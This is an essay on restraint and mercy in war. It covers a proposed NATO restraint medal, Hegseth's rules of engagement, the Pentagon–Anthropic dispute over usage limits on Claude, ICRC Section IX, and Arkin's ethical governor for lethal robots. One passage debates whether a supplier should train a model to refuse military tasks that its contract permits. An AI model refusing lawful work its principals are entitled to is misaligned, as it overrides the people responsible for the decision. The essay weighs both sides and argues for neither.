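In April 2010 Nick Carter, the British general commanding NATO troops in southern Afghanistan, proposed giving soldiers awards for "courageous restraint". According to Fox News, he raised the idea when McChrystal's senior enlisted adviser visited Kandahar. Less than a week earlier, American troops near the city had fired on a civilian bus and killed four people.

A spokesman for the headquarters argued that soldiers who risk their own safety by holding fire to protect civilians show courage much like the kind that earns medals in combat (quoted in Duck of Minerva's *“Courageous Restraint” Medal*, 2010). Critics feared a medal for restraint would confuse troops about when to fight. NATO dropped the idea within months, and Snopes (2010) confirmed that nobody had ever received the medal.

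Medals for valour usually go to people who have done more than their duty. A soldier who did not call for a strike that the directive forbade had only followed orders, even if doing so took courage. The proposed award makes more sense for a soldier who could have called for a strike under the self-defence exception but accepted danger to spare the family in the house.

| Situation | Did the law allow an air strike? | Did the directive allow it? | What holding fire amounts to |
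|---|---|---|---|
| Two fighters in a crowded house, where civilian harm would be excessive | No | No | Obeying the law |
| Two fighters in a house with one family, and the patrol can withdraw safely | Probably | No | Obeying the order |
| The same house, but the patrol is in danger and has no other way out | Probably | Yes | Courageous restraint, for the family's sake |
| One fighter asleep in an empty field | Yes | Yes | Mercy, if the soldiers spare him for his own sake |

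McChrystal could also have written an order against shooting the sleeping man in the last case, much as Lieber's sentry rule had protected pickets in the American Civil War. Soldiers who then left him alone would have been obeying the order, and he would have lived whether they pitied him or wanted him dead and held fire only to avoid a court martial.

A commander can therefore require restraint in a whole class of situations, but a soldier who holds fire because of an order is showing obedience rather than mercy. If the purpose is to save lives, an order may be preferable to relying on mercy, because it works even on soldiers who feel nothing for the enemy. But no commander foresees every case, and in the cases his order doesn't cover, the enemy's life still depends on the soldier's own choice.

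### Hegseth's rules of engagement

On 30 September 2025, just after the Trump administration began calling the Pentagon the Department of War, Hegseth called hundreds of generals and admirals to a Marine Corps base in Virginia. In his speech, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth Addresses General and Flag Officers at Quantico* (Hegseth, 2025), he presented the new name as the end of an era. In passages that Just Security quoted, he said the military did not fight with "stupid rules of engagement" and promised to "untie the hands of our warfighters". He repeated the phrase on 2 March 2026, at a briefing on Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran.

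He did not set out new rules of engagement in either speech. Olay's *Hegseth Announces Series of War Department Reforms in Sweeping Speech* lists the subjects of the ten directives Hegseth announced in Virginia, including equal-opportunity procedures, fitness and grooming standards, hazing and mandatory training, all of which are personnel matters. Rules of engagement for current operations are mostly secret, so outsiders cannot easily tell how far the written rules have changed.

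Hegseth argues for looser rules because he says caution imposed from above gets soldiers killed and prevents them from winning. Events in 2010 give this some support, since troops in Afghanistan apparently held back from strikes they could have called. The opposing argument is that rules of engagement exist to serve the war's purpose. *Hegseth’s 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026) describes them as a formal system for tying decisions about force to strategy, law and the control of escalation. McChrystal, for example, restricted air strikes because he thought the strikes were losing him the war.

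Secretary Hegseth, who dislikes restrictions, said in a public discussion transcribed by the Reagan Foundation that he believed in leaving decisions to local commanders as much as possible. But he had kept the decision on the first strike of the Caribbean campaign for himself.

Looser rules allow soldiers to shoot more people, which also gives them more lawful shots to decline. Hegseth's policy, if commanders carry it out, therefore leaves more to soldiers' own judgement. Whether they use that freedom to spare anyone depends partly on what their superiors praise, and in Virginia Hegseth praised those who "hunt and kill" the country's enemies. A weapon that attacks every target its orders permit would spare none of them, so each restriction a commander removed would add to the people it killed.

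### "Any lawful use"

Hegseth did put one policy on limits beyond the law in writing. On 9 January 2026 he ordered the Pentagon to include an "any lawful use" provision in every contract to buy AI services. The provision prevents the supplier from forbidding any use the law permits, but leaves the Pentagon free to set stricter limits for itself.

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, would not accept this. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) summarises the dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Officials gave the company a high-level security clearance while those terms were in force, and in July 2025 they awarded it an agreement worth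 up to $200 million.

That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions. The company gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to officials that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might do. He argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

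Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later observed that these threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

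Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation, which he formally issued on 3 March. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different statutes, and the courts reached different results:

- In August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had denied it due process, and had no real basis for fearing sabotage.
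- In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one. The majority, whom ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes, had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that the statute turns on "what Anthropic does, not why".

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed pro-executive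 rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and can bar contractors from using it in defence work, but other federal agencies can still buy from Anthropic.

### Who should set the stricter limit

The judges ruled on what the government could do to Anthropic, not on whether a software maker should set limits on lawful military uses. Each side has serious arguments on the second question.

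The Pentagon's main argument is about authority. Voters choose the president, who appoints the defence secretary, and both answer for how the country fights, but nobody elected Anthropic. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, adds the practical argument that a supplier who reserves control over lawful uses creates uncertainty about whether an essential system will work when troops need it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, gave a similar reason on television on 20 November 2026. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic forbids the use of its software for battlefield management and weapons development, which is the work military suppliers do. His complaint is broader than the dispute Lin described, in which only two restrictions remained.

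According to WFMD, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell also said in February that the department had no interest in what Anthropic refuses to provide, namely mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the restrictions would have constrained the department little at the time. An official could still object to needing a company's permission later for a weapon he may not want today.

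Anthropic's best argument is that it understands how its own models behave and fail. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and said his proposals came from this understanding. A general who knows more than an engineer about a valley in Afghanistan may still know much less about when a model will mistake a farmer for a fighter. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former officials also told the appeals court that companies cannot keep a commitment to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation.

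The argument from knowledge supports limits that depend on what a system can do reliably. It gives a company much less authority over a purely moral question, such as whether to spare an enemy soldier whom the system has identified correctly. A commander has advantages over a supplier on such questions, because he knows the campaign, can see the effect of an order, and can change it when it goes wrong, as Petraeus did after thirteen months. But his successor can also abolish it, and a rule that protected Afghan families in 2009 depended on one general's theory of how to win.

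If a company states its limits before signing a contract, the government can buy elsewhere, and Lin stressed that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers. That freedom is harder to use once an army depends on one product. The Pentagon required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months after the designation, and used the company's models in the war with Iran.

It also matters whether a limit is written into the contract or trained into the model. Lin found that the restrictions on the Pentagon were purely contractual, and that Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see how the military used Claude. The appeals court was more concerned with training, and accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably fear a future version designed to refuse tasks that the contract allowed. An officer can break a contractual limit, as he can break a rule of engagement, and answer for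 it afterwards. If a company instead trained a model to refuse, it would refuse even when the officer had a good reason to override it, and he might first discover this in the middle of an operation.

Amodei's stated objection to lethal autonomous warfare was that Claude might make mistakes. A more reliable model would weaken that objection, but somebody would still have to decide whether it should fire at every lawful target it recognised.

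## The Red Cross proposal to make restraint a legal duty, 2009

A rule of international law is harder for an army to drop than a general's orders or a supplier's terms. In 2009 the ICRC argued that the law of war already forbids killing lawful targets when there is plainly no need to. If so, some soldiers who seemed to show mercy were only doing what the law required. Many military lawyers reject the argument, and a machine that applied the law exactly would behave differently depending on who is right.

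### Section IX

The argument fills six pages of the ICRC's *Direct Participation in Hostilities*, the guidance in which Melzer set his three conditions for attacking a civilian. Having explained whom soldiers may attack, Melzer turned in Section IX to how much force they may use. He concluded that they may use no more than is "actually necessary" to achieve a legitimate military aim in the situation they face. His reasoning runs roughly like this:

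1. The treaties ban certain weapons and methods, such as poison and the refusal to take prisoners. Otherwise they do not regulate how much force soldiers may use against a lawful target.
2. The treaties merely withhold protection from such a person, which is not the same as granting a right to kill him whatever the circumstances.
3. Two principles that underlie the whole law of war therefore have to fill the gap. Military necessity permits only the force that a side needs to make the enemy submit, at the least cost in life and resources. Humanity forbids any suffering, injury or destruction that this purpose does not require.
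4. Together the two principles narrow what soldiers may do, from everything the law does not expressly forbid to what is actually necessary.

Melzer took his definition of necessity from the British military manual of 2004 and cited similar wording in American, French, German and Swiss manuals, so those states can hardly object to it. Step 3 is easier to challenge. Melzer accepts that the principles only guide the interpretation of specific rules and cannot override them. But he also says that no specific rule governs the degree of force, so a critic can ask what the principles are supposed to interpret. Melzer relies here on the Martens clause, which has appeared in treaties since 1899 and keeps civilians and combatants protected by "the principles of humanity" where the treaties have no rule of their own.

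He gives three examples of people whom soldiers could attack but might not need to kill:

- A civilian sits unarmed in a restaurant and uses a phone to pass targeting information to an attacking air force. If the other side firmly controls the area, its troops may be able to arrest him without added risk to themselves or to bystanders.
- An insurgent commander leaves his weapons and uniform behind to visit relatives in government territory. He is still a lawful target, but the police may be able to arrest him.
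- A crowd of unarmed civilians blocks a bridge to stop government troops who are chasing insurgents. The crowd is probably taking a direct part in hostilities, but the troops can usually clear the bridge without shooting anyone.

The duty is narrow. Soldiers need not put themselves or civilians in extra danger to take an armed enemy alive. In large battles between organised forces, Melzer thinks the principles of military necessity and humanity are unlikely to add anything to the specific rules. They matter more as one side gains control of the area, and most where troops pursue selected individuals in conditions close to ordinary policing.

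The ICRC's outside experts still disagreed about whether the law requires such restraint. One group held that soldiers may kill a lawful target only if they cannot capture him, and another that the law contains no such duty. Yet nobody in either group claimed that soldiers must take added risks to spare an enemy, or that they could lawfully kill someone where there was manifestly no military need. *Summary Report* (Melzer, 2008) records that several experts at the fifth meeting thought the disagreement was not fundamental. No one had called it appropriate in practice to kill unarmed enemies whom troops could clearly capture without undue risk.

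### The objections

W. Hays Parks, an American colonel, attacked Section IX in an article subtitled "No Mandate, No Expertise, and Legally Incorrect", calling its theory "flawed beyond repair". The Lieber Institute's *Hays Parks and Direct Participation in Hostilities* describes his advice and writing on direct participation as highly influential. His complaint about the mandate is easy to understand, because the project was about when civilians take part in hostilities, but Section IX covers everyone whom soldiers may attack, including enemy troops in uniform. According to Goodman (2013), in *The Power to Kill or Capture Enemy Combatants*, several of the outside experts said that Section IX's late appearance surprised them.

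Michael Schmitt, an American specialist who had written one of the project's founding papers, was among those who took their names off the final draft. Schmitt (2010), in *The Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*, adds that the ICRC then took the unusual step of publishing the document without naming any participants. The document's opening caveat, quoted in National Security Law Brief's *ICRC Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*, presents the recommendations as the ICRC's own view of how to interpret existing rules, not as new law. That largely answers the charge about the mandate, but it also means Section IX's authority depends entirely on its reasoning.

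A more serious objection comes from the treaty text. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires an attacker who can choose between several targets of similar military value to pick the one that endangers civilians least. Schmitt points out that no equivalent article protects combatants. States could have written one, since they wrote this rule for civilians.

The critics also say that armies show this kind of restraint as a matter of policy. In 2011 John Brennan, then President Obama's counterterrorism adviser, said that the government had an "unqualified preference" for capturing suspected terrorists so that it could question them. McChrystal limited air strikes for strategic reasons. Neither man was describing a legal duty to the enemy. Goodman replies that the critics should produce examples of a state killing an enemy unnecessarily and claiming a right to do so.

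The rule would also be hard to apply under fire. A soldier who enters a dark room and finds an armed man has perhaps a second to act, which is too little time to work out whether he could safely capture him. Schmitt objects to the word "actually", because a soldier might reasonably believe that a shot was necessary and turn out to be wrong. Melzer's exemption for risk covers most cases like the dark room, and he has written elsewhere that a breach of the rule would not be a crime. Goodman suggests other ways to soften the rule, such as presuming that an attack was necessary unless someone proves otherwise, or placing the duty mainly on the people who plan operations. A commander who gives his men only machine guns to clear the civilians off the bridge has already made unnecessary killing likely.

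Corn, Blank and colleagues (2013), in *Belligerent Targeting and the Invalidity of a Least Harmful Means Rule*, object to the whole approach. They hold that once soldiers have identified an enemy fighter, the law lets them use lethal force as a first resort until he is hors de combat. In their view, soldiers don't have to ask whether killing a particular fighter is necessary.

### Goodman's case from the treaties

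Ryan Goodman, a law professor at New York University, agrees with the critics that the ICRC relied too heavily on general principles, but he reaches much the same conclusion as the ICRC from two articles of Additional Protocol I.

The definition of hors de combat in Article 41 includes a person who "is in the power of an adverse Party". Earlier treaties used narrower wording. The 1929 convention on prisoners of war covered soldiers whom the enemy had captured, and the 1949 one covered those who had "fallen into the power" of the enemy. According to the ICRC's commentary, the 1977 change to "is" extends the wording to people whom nobody has yet seized, for example when land forces have such superior firepower that they can force an enemy to stop fighting. Goodman concludes that a soldier who is completely defenceless and at his enemy's mercy already has protection, even if he has not surrendered.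 Goodman's reading would be stricter than Section IX, because wilfully killing a person who is hors de combat is a war crime.

The drafting history gives Goodman some support. In 1970 the UN Secretary-General proposed protecting any combatant who obviously had no weapons left, and the ICRC's 1973 draft covered an enemy who "no longer has any means of defence". But Uruguay, Spain and Venezuela objected to that phrase, and it is missing from the final text. Goodman thinks the drafters replaced it with something broader, but its removal could equally mean that they could not agree to protect a man merely because he was defenceless.

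His other source is Article 35, which forbids weapons and methods of warfare that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. Goodman traces the ban to the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, in which states agreed that the only legitimate aim in war is to weaken the enemy's forces, and that weapons which make death inevitable exceed that aim. He points out that this is odd from a purely military point of view, since a wounded man may recover and fight again, and a weapon that always killed would prevent that. By giving up such weapons, states accepted that putting a man out of action is enough.

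In 1973, a group of experts, mostly from governments, met in Geneva and applied the same idea to individuals. They wrote that soldiers should not injure a man they can take prisoner, or kill a man they can stop by injuring him. Parks had dismissed this sentence as the personal opinion of Jean Pictet, a former vice-president of the ICRC, but Goodman shows that it came from the group's joint report. The sentence is still weaker evidence than Goodman suggests, because the experts were discussing which bullets cause needless wounds. A state that promises to use only ordinary bullets has not obviously promised to hold fire when it could take a prisoner.

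In Goodman's examples, the people his rule would restrain are not making hurried decisions. In one, a special forces unit has secured a house and finds the commander it came for in the shower, with his back turned. The soldiers could easily seize him, but they shoot him in the head. In another, a platoon with plenty of time drops grenades on a man trapped at the bottom of a well with a handgun and no food. In a third, officials decide weeks ahead to kill a man, even though capturing him would be easier, because a prisoner would cause diplomatic trouble. Goodman also quotes an American official who gave "There is nowhere to put them" as the reason capturing militants had become less attractive after the government closed its secret prisons.

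Both groups of ICRC experts accepted that a manifestly needless killing is unlawful, so the central question is what counts as a military need. If killing an enemy soldier always brings some military gain, because a dead man needs no guards and cannot escape, then the rule prohibits almost no killings. But if the only gain is putting him out of action, shooting the man in the shower achieves nothing that arresting him would not. The St Petersburg Declaration supports the second view, though it dealt with the design of weapons, not the decision to fire them.

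In *Corn, Blank, Jenks, and Jensen Respond to Goodman on Capture-Instead-of-Kill* (2013), four of Goodman's opponents called his position a dangerous conflation of law and policy. Another, Ohlin, asked in the subtitle of *The Capture-Kill Debate* (2013) whether Goodman had found lost legislative history or written revisionist history.

### The Israeli judgment of 2006

The Supreme Court of Israel had already imposed a duty of this kind in December 2006, when it ruled on the government's policy of targeted killings. It held that forces may not attack a civilian who is taking a direct part in hostilities "if a less harmful means can be employed", and that they should first consider arrest, investigation and trial. Melzer cites the judgment in support of Section IX.

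The court said arrest might be impossible because there is no opportunity, because it would endanger nearby civilians more than an attack would, or because it would put soldiers' lives at such great risk that the law does not demand it. The judges thought arrest might be especially practical under occupation, where the army controls the area.

The Israeli court's rule requires more of soldiers than Section IX does. Melzer excuses them from any added risk, whereas the court excused them only when the risk was very great, which implies that they must sometimes accept a smaller one. The case, however, concerned civilians who join the fighting. Goodman treats the judgment as a precedent for enemy combatants generally, but the passage he quotes does not mention soldiers of a regular army.

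### Where states stand

Goodman groups Colombia with Israel as more demanding than the ICRC, because Colombia's 2009 military manual excuses soldiers from using lesser force only where this would bring "unacceptable risks" or make the operation less effective. He also lists the US Navy's 1987 handbook, Ecuador's naval manual and similar provisions from sixteen other countries, which end the right to attack once a combatant is "no longer capable of resistance", or words to that effect. These provisions protect the man trapped on the ground with rifles all round him more than a bather whose rifle is lying on his clothes.

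The United States, the most active military power, does not follow Section IX. The 2019 Army and Marine Corps handbook permits attacks on enemy combatants regardless of whether troops could have captured them. Section IX is therefore best understood as a serious but contested reading of the law.

American commanders can still order captures, as Brennan said their rules of engagement did in 2011. But a later government can withdraw such an order, and if Section IX is wrong about the law, doing so is legal.

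### A spotter, a bather and a column

Suppose a small girl is scouting for the enemy in a town the soldiers hold, and one soldier is close enough to take her by the arm. Her case is very similar to that of the civilian in the restaurant. Section IX requires the soldiers to detain her, but the American reading allows them to shoot her.

The girl Scharre's team watched on the Afghan border is a harder case. The team was alone above a hostile village, so it might not have been able to seize her without added risk, and Section IX would then not have required it to try. But the rule also forbids killing that serves no military purpose, even when capture is impossible. On Melzer's reading, shooting her would therefore have been illegal if she had already sent her report and had nothing to add, though it would have served a military purpose if she was still telling the fighters how to approach.

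Suppose an enemy soldier is bathing on the far side of a river. The patrol cannot reach him without crossing open water, and if it calls on him to surrender, it reveals itself and he may get to his rifle. His death would weaken the enemy's forces, so Section IX permits the shot, and sparing him remains an act of mercy rather than a duty. The commander in Goodman's shower example is just as naked and unaware, but soldiers would have to capture him because they are standing behind him. Restrepo's moral case for sparing such men depends heavily on their not knowing the danger, while Section IX's rule depends on what the attackers can safely do.

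The proposed duty would not apply to most of Walzer's stories. Graves's bather was seven hundred yards away, and Lussu could not have captured the Austrian officer in his trench. Only Owen's running German, whom the British soon caught with little difficulty, seems like someone they might have had a duty to capture.

The rule protects a retreating column even less. Its soldiers still have their weapons and may fight again within days, and this is the kind of large confrontation in which Melzer expects the principles to add nothing. Grant could lawfully have shelled the Confederates at Petersburg under either reading. But if the column has run out of ammunition and the enemy has surrounded it, its soldiers may be hors de combat before anyone raises a white flag, according to the ICRC commentary on Article 41.

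| Situation | Narrow reading: force is lawful until surrender, capture or disabling wounds | Section IX or Goodman's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Child spotter within reach, in a town the soldiers hold | Holding fire is optional | Duty to detain her |
| Child spotter out of reach, still guiding an attack | Optional | Optional |
| Child spotter out of reach, with nothing left to report | Optional | Probably a duty to hold fire |
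| Soldier bathing across a river | Optional | Optional |
| Commander in the shower, with soldiers behind him | Optional | Duty to capture him |
| Armed column in retreat | Optional | Optional |
| Surrounded column without ammunition | Optional until it surrenders | Probably a duty to stop firing |

### What an exact machine would do

On the narrow reading, a weapon instructed to attack every lawful target would fire in all seven situations. If its designers wrote Section IX and Goodman's reading of Article 41 into its legal rules, it would hold fire in four of them, even without a rule about children or a capacity for pity. Shany and Shereshevsky's fear that autonomous weapons would use force to the full extent of the law is therefore partly about which version of the law engineers would program.

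The stricter version would be much harder to program, because the weapon would have to estimate whether anybody could capture the target, and at what risk. A drone that carries only missiles cannot arrest anyone, so if its designers considered only what the drone itself could do, killing would always appear to be the least harmful means available. In his example of the visiting insurgent, Melzer instead asks what the government's soldiers or police could do. By that standard, a drone above a town that its own army controlled would have to report the man's position and wait for them. One could also apply Goodman's point about planners and blame a commander who had sent only missile drones to such a town.

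Section IX might require more restraint from some machines than from soldiers. It does not require soldiers to capture an enemy when the attempt would endanger them, but a ground robot that corners an armed man may risk only itself. To justify killing him when no troops or civilians are nearby, its owners would have to argue that the risk of losing the robot made his death necessary.

Shooting the bather across the river is lawful on both readings, so a weapon that took every lawful shot would kill him.

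## Arkin's ethical governor and a rule for child spotters

Ronald Arkin designed a robot that would leave the bather alone unless somebody had ordered it to attack people like him. Arkin, the roboticist who relies on the Army's survey of American troops in Iraq, described the design in a 2007 technical report and a 2009 book. The robot may fire only if no rule forbids the shot and an order requires it, so it does not attack every lawful target. It would have endangered the girl on the Afghan border only if a commander had ordered attacks on spotters. Protecting her even then would have required a rule about children. Such a rule can be written in one sentence, but its effect depends on how reliably the robot recognises a child and how the enemy responds.

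The US Army Research Office funded the work with a three-year, $300,000 grant. According to Communications of the ACM, this was far less than Arkin's earlier Pentagon grants, and he suggested that the amount might reflect the department's level of enthusiasm for the subject. In his final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), Arkin described the software as an artificial "conscience".

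### How the governor decides

The central component is the ethical governor, which Arkin named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. Another part of the robot's software proposes actions, including attacks, and the governor checks each attack before the command reaches the weapons. It can block an attack or change how the robot carries it out, but it cannot start one.

If ρ is the action the robot is about to take and *U* is the set of all unethical lethal actions, the governor must ensure that ρ ∉ *U*. If ρ is in *U*, the governor replaces it with a "null response", and the robot does not fire.

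Each rule is a short database record with a description in words, the law or order behind the rule, a formula that the program can check, and a switch that makes the rule active or inactive. A rule either forbids lethal force or requires it. Prohibitions come from the law of war or from rules of engagement, but obligations come only from rules of engagement. The robot stores the law in long-term memory, which nobody can change without special "two-key" permission, and stores the rules for a particular mission in short-term memory.

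The robot fires only if all of these conditions hold:

1. It has authority to use lethal force, the attack is militarily necessary, and a person has accepted responsibility for it.
2. It is certain enough about what the target is. The sensors attach a degree of certainty to each identification, and somebody sets the required minimum before the mission. Below that minimum the robot holds fire, and it may move to get a better view.
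3. No active prohibition applies. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot tells friendly forces to take him prisoner.
4. At least one active obligation applies. Otherwise the robot leaves the target alone and continues its mission.
5. Some combination of weapon and aiming point would disable the target without too much harm to civilians, given how important the target is. The program searches for the least harmful combination and holds fire if it finds none that is acceptable.

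Communications of the ACM also describes the central test as checking for a human-generated obligation to engage and for any active prohibition. Where the law permits more than one act, a machine needs a second rule to choose between them, and the obligation is that rule. The law of war never obliges anyone to fire, so a robot programmed with all of it but given no orders would never shoot anybody.

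| | Some order requires the attack | No order requires it |
|---|---|---|
| No prohibition applies | Fire, if civilian harm is acceptable | Hold fire |
| A prohibition applies | Hold fire | Hold fire |

The number of lawful targets the robot spares therefore depends on how officers write its obligations. Ordinary rules of engagement mostly tell troops when they may fire, but the governor has no category for permission. Suppose the rules permit troops to attack enemy fighters. A soldier might shoot a fighter on sentry duty and spare another who is bathing. If the officers enter the permission as an obligation, the robot will attack both men, and if they leave it out, the robot will attack neither. To reproduce the soldier's choice, they would have to specify which fighters the robot must attack, which means deciding in advance whether to spare the bather.

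Zając discusses the philosopher Alex Leveringhaus's objection that a machine will always attack once it has identified a legitimate target. Arkin's robot is a counterexample as long as its orders are narrow. If it were ordered to engage every enemy fighter, the objection would apply to it.

### Overruling the robot

*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) described a further component, the responsibility advisor, which makes clear before a mission who will answer for the robot's use of force. It also lets people overrule the governor in either direction. An operator can stop an attack with what Arkin compared to "a big red button that says 'don't shoot' on it". To force an attack that the governor has blocked, the operator first learns the reason for the block, and two people must then approve the shot. The system reports the case to military lawyers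 for review, which Arkin hoped would discourage illegal attacks.

The red button lets a person spare a lawful target for any reason, including mercy. It helps only if somebody is watching and the radio link works, and an army may want an autonomous weapon because it expects to have neither. The opposite override weakens the governor's guarantee, since two people who agree can make the robot fire at someone its rules protect.

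Before building any of this, Arkin's group ran an online survey about robots in war. Of the respondents, 59 per cent thought an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it finds unethical, and 66 per cent wanted higher ethical standards for a robot than for a soldier. The typical respondent was a young American or western European man who liked technology, so the survey is weak evidence of what soldiers or the public think.

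In the same survey, 59 per cent of respondents said sympathy would benefit a military robot, and 49 per cent said guilt would. Arkin's group built a version of guilt that changes the robot's behaviour after it has done something unethical. Lawfully killing a spotter would presumably not trigger it, so it would not make the robot more reluctant to shoot one. Sympathy was closer to what Orwell felt when he saw the man holding up his trousers, but Arkin's report lists no implementation of it.

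### What the simulations showed

Arkin's group tested the governor in MissionLab, its own simulation software. A simulated drone flew a set route over an area with two zones where it was allowed to attack. The programmers set the drone's control software to propose an attack on every enemy it identified, so any restraint had to come from the governor.

In one scenario the drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, inside an attack zone. The governor blocks the attack because the cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. The written rule forbids attacks on cultural property, but the governor's formula is stricter than the law and forbids attacks on any target *near* a cultural landmark. Shooting at a soldier beside a grave is not obviously an attack on the cemetery, so the drone may have spared lawful targets because of how a programmer translated the law. The mourning made no difference.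 If the soldiers had held the funeral in an open field, and the orders had required attacks on enemy groups, the drone would have fired.

*In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* compares this scenario with the American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015. It argues that a drone with Arkin's software and the hospital's coordinates would not have fired there unless a human had overridden it. That would be a real benefit, but it concerns a building the law already protects.

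In the other scenario, an enemy convoy stands between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. No prohibition rules out an attack altogether, and the drone is under orders to engage enemy convoys. The program then compares weapons and release points. The drone's 500-pound bomb has an assumed 90 per cent chance of disabling a small convoy, against 20 per cent for a Hellfire missile. The program rejects release points that would damage the hospital or the apartment building, and finds one that spares both but may kill the people in the taxi. The drone attacks because the programmers had rated the convoy important enough to justify a low level of civilian harm.

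These simulations tested the program's logic, but not whether a robot can tell a fighter from a mourner, because the governor acted only after the drone had correctly identified the target. The figures for the weapons and for acceptable civilian harm were invented. Arkin's accounts describe no trial with a real armed aircraft, or against an enemy who tried to deceive its sensors. Schneier (2008), in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, quotes the 2007 report's conclusion that these first steps were "very preliminary". After handing in the finished project, Arkin told *Communications of the ACM* that only the Pentagon could say whether it would use the design.

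### A robot that can wait

Arkin's *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* gives six reasons why robots might behave better than soldiers. The most relevant here is that a robot does not need to protect itself. If it is unsure about a target, it can wait, because a commander can accept losing it. The argument is older than the book, since lemonodor's *Ethics in Lethal Robots* (2008) quotes it from the technical report.

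Suppose 50 drivers fail to stop at a checkpoint and one of them has a bomb. If soldiers fire at every car that fails to stop, they will kill 49 harmless drivers. If they wait for proof, the bomber may kill several soldiers. If only robots stand at the barrier and they wait for proof, the army may lose a few machines but save the 49 drivers.

Arkin makes this argument about doubtful targets, but it also applies to people whose status is clear, because using a robot would make it less risky to spare them. A ground robot could make the offer of surrender that Restrepo had in mind by walking up to a man resting by a stream, announcing itself and waiting for his answer. The army would lose surprise and might lose the robot.

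But robots often have more than themselves to protect. If a robot escorts a patrol, the soldiers behind it bear the risk while it waits. A small drone may have only minutes of battery left. An army may also program an expensive robot to protect itself or avoid capture. Even a robot with no need for self-preservation won't spare anyone unless its designers program it to, and if ordered to attack spotters, it would still target the girl.

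Arkin was trying to reduce unlawful killing rather than preserve mercy. His discussion of soldiers' failings includes their reluctance to shoot. It cites Marshall's doubtful figure of 15 per cent, and wrongly says it came from interviews with 400 men rather than 400 companies. Arkin's case that robots could obey the law better than soldiers doesn't depend on that figure, but the passage suggests that he saw soldiers' failure to fire as a weakness.

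### A rule for child spotters

A remote Afghan valley was not the kind of place Arkin had in mind. He told The World (2013) that he was designing for "the war after next" and for total war, not for places with many civilians. A commander who nevertheless sent such a robot to the valley, with an order to attack anyone who reported his troops' position, could protect children by adding one prohibition. In Arkin's format it would look roughly like this:

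| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Rules of engagement |
| Description | No lethal force against a person judged to be a child unless an attack by that person is imminent |
| Formula | Target identified AND judged to be a child AND NOT about to attack |

The governor lets an obligation take effect only when firing would violate no prohibition, so this rule would protect the girl despite the order about spotters. The robot could identify with certainty that she was reporting the soldiers' position and still hold fire.

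If the commander stored the rule in the short-term memory, an officer could switch it off for the next mission, but the officer would need two-key permission if it were in the long-term memory with the law of war.

How well the rule works depends on how well the robot recognises children. Suppose the robot meets 1,000 spotters, all lawful targets, and 100 of them are children, none of whom is about to attack anyone. Suppose too that it kills everyone it attacks. If it recognises 90 per cent of the children and mistakes 5 per cent of the 900 adults for children, it spares 90 children and 45 adults, and kills the other 10 children and 855 adults.

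The designers can trade one kind of error for the other by changing how sure the robot must be that someone is an adult. The other rows use further invented error rates:

| Setting | Children recognised | Adults mistaken for children | Children killed | Adults spared | All spotters spared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | – | – | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Loose | 70% | 1% | 30 | 9 | 79 |
| Original | 90% | 5% | 10 | 45 | 135 |
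| Strict | 98% | 20% | 2 | 180 | 278 |

To compare the settings, assume that each spotter who goes free later leads to an average of 0.02 deaths on the robot's own side. The original setting then leads to 135 × 0.02 = 2.7 deaths and saves 90 children, or one death for about every 33 children saved. The strict setting saves only 8 more children and leads to another 2.9 deaths, or one for about every 3 children. Many people who would accept the first trade-off would hesitate over the second, although the strict setting also spares another 135 adults, whose lives count unless one gives enemies no weight.

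The rule would also protect children wrongly taken for spotters, whom these numbers leave out. Most children on a hillside are not spotters. If the robot saw 5,000 such children and mistook 1 per cent of them for spotters, then without the rule it would attack 50 children who had done nothing. With the same recognition rate, the rule would save 45 of them. Scharre's team suspected the girl because she kept looking at them, and a robot that learned to look for that behaviour would often be wrong.

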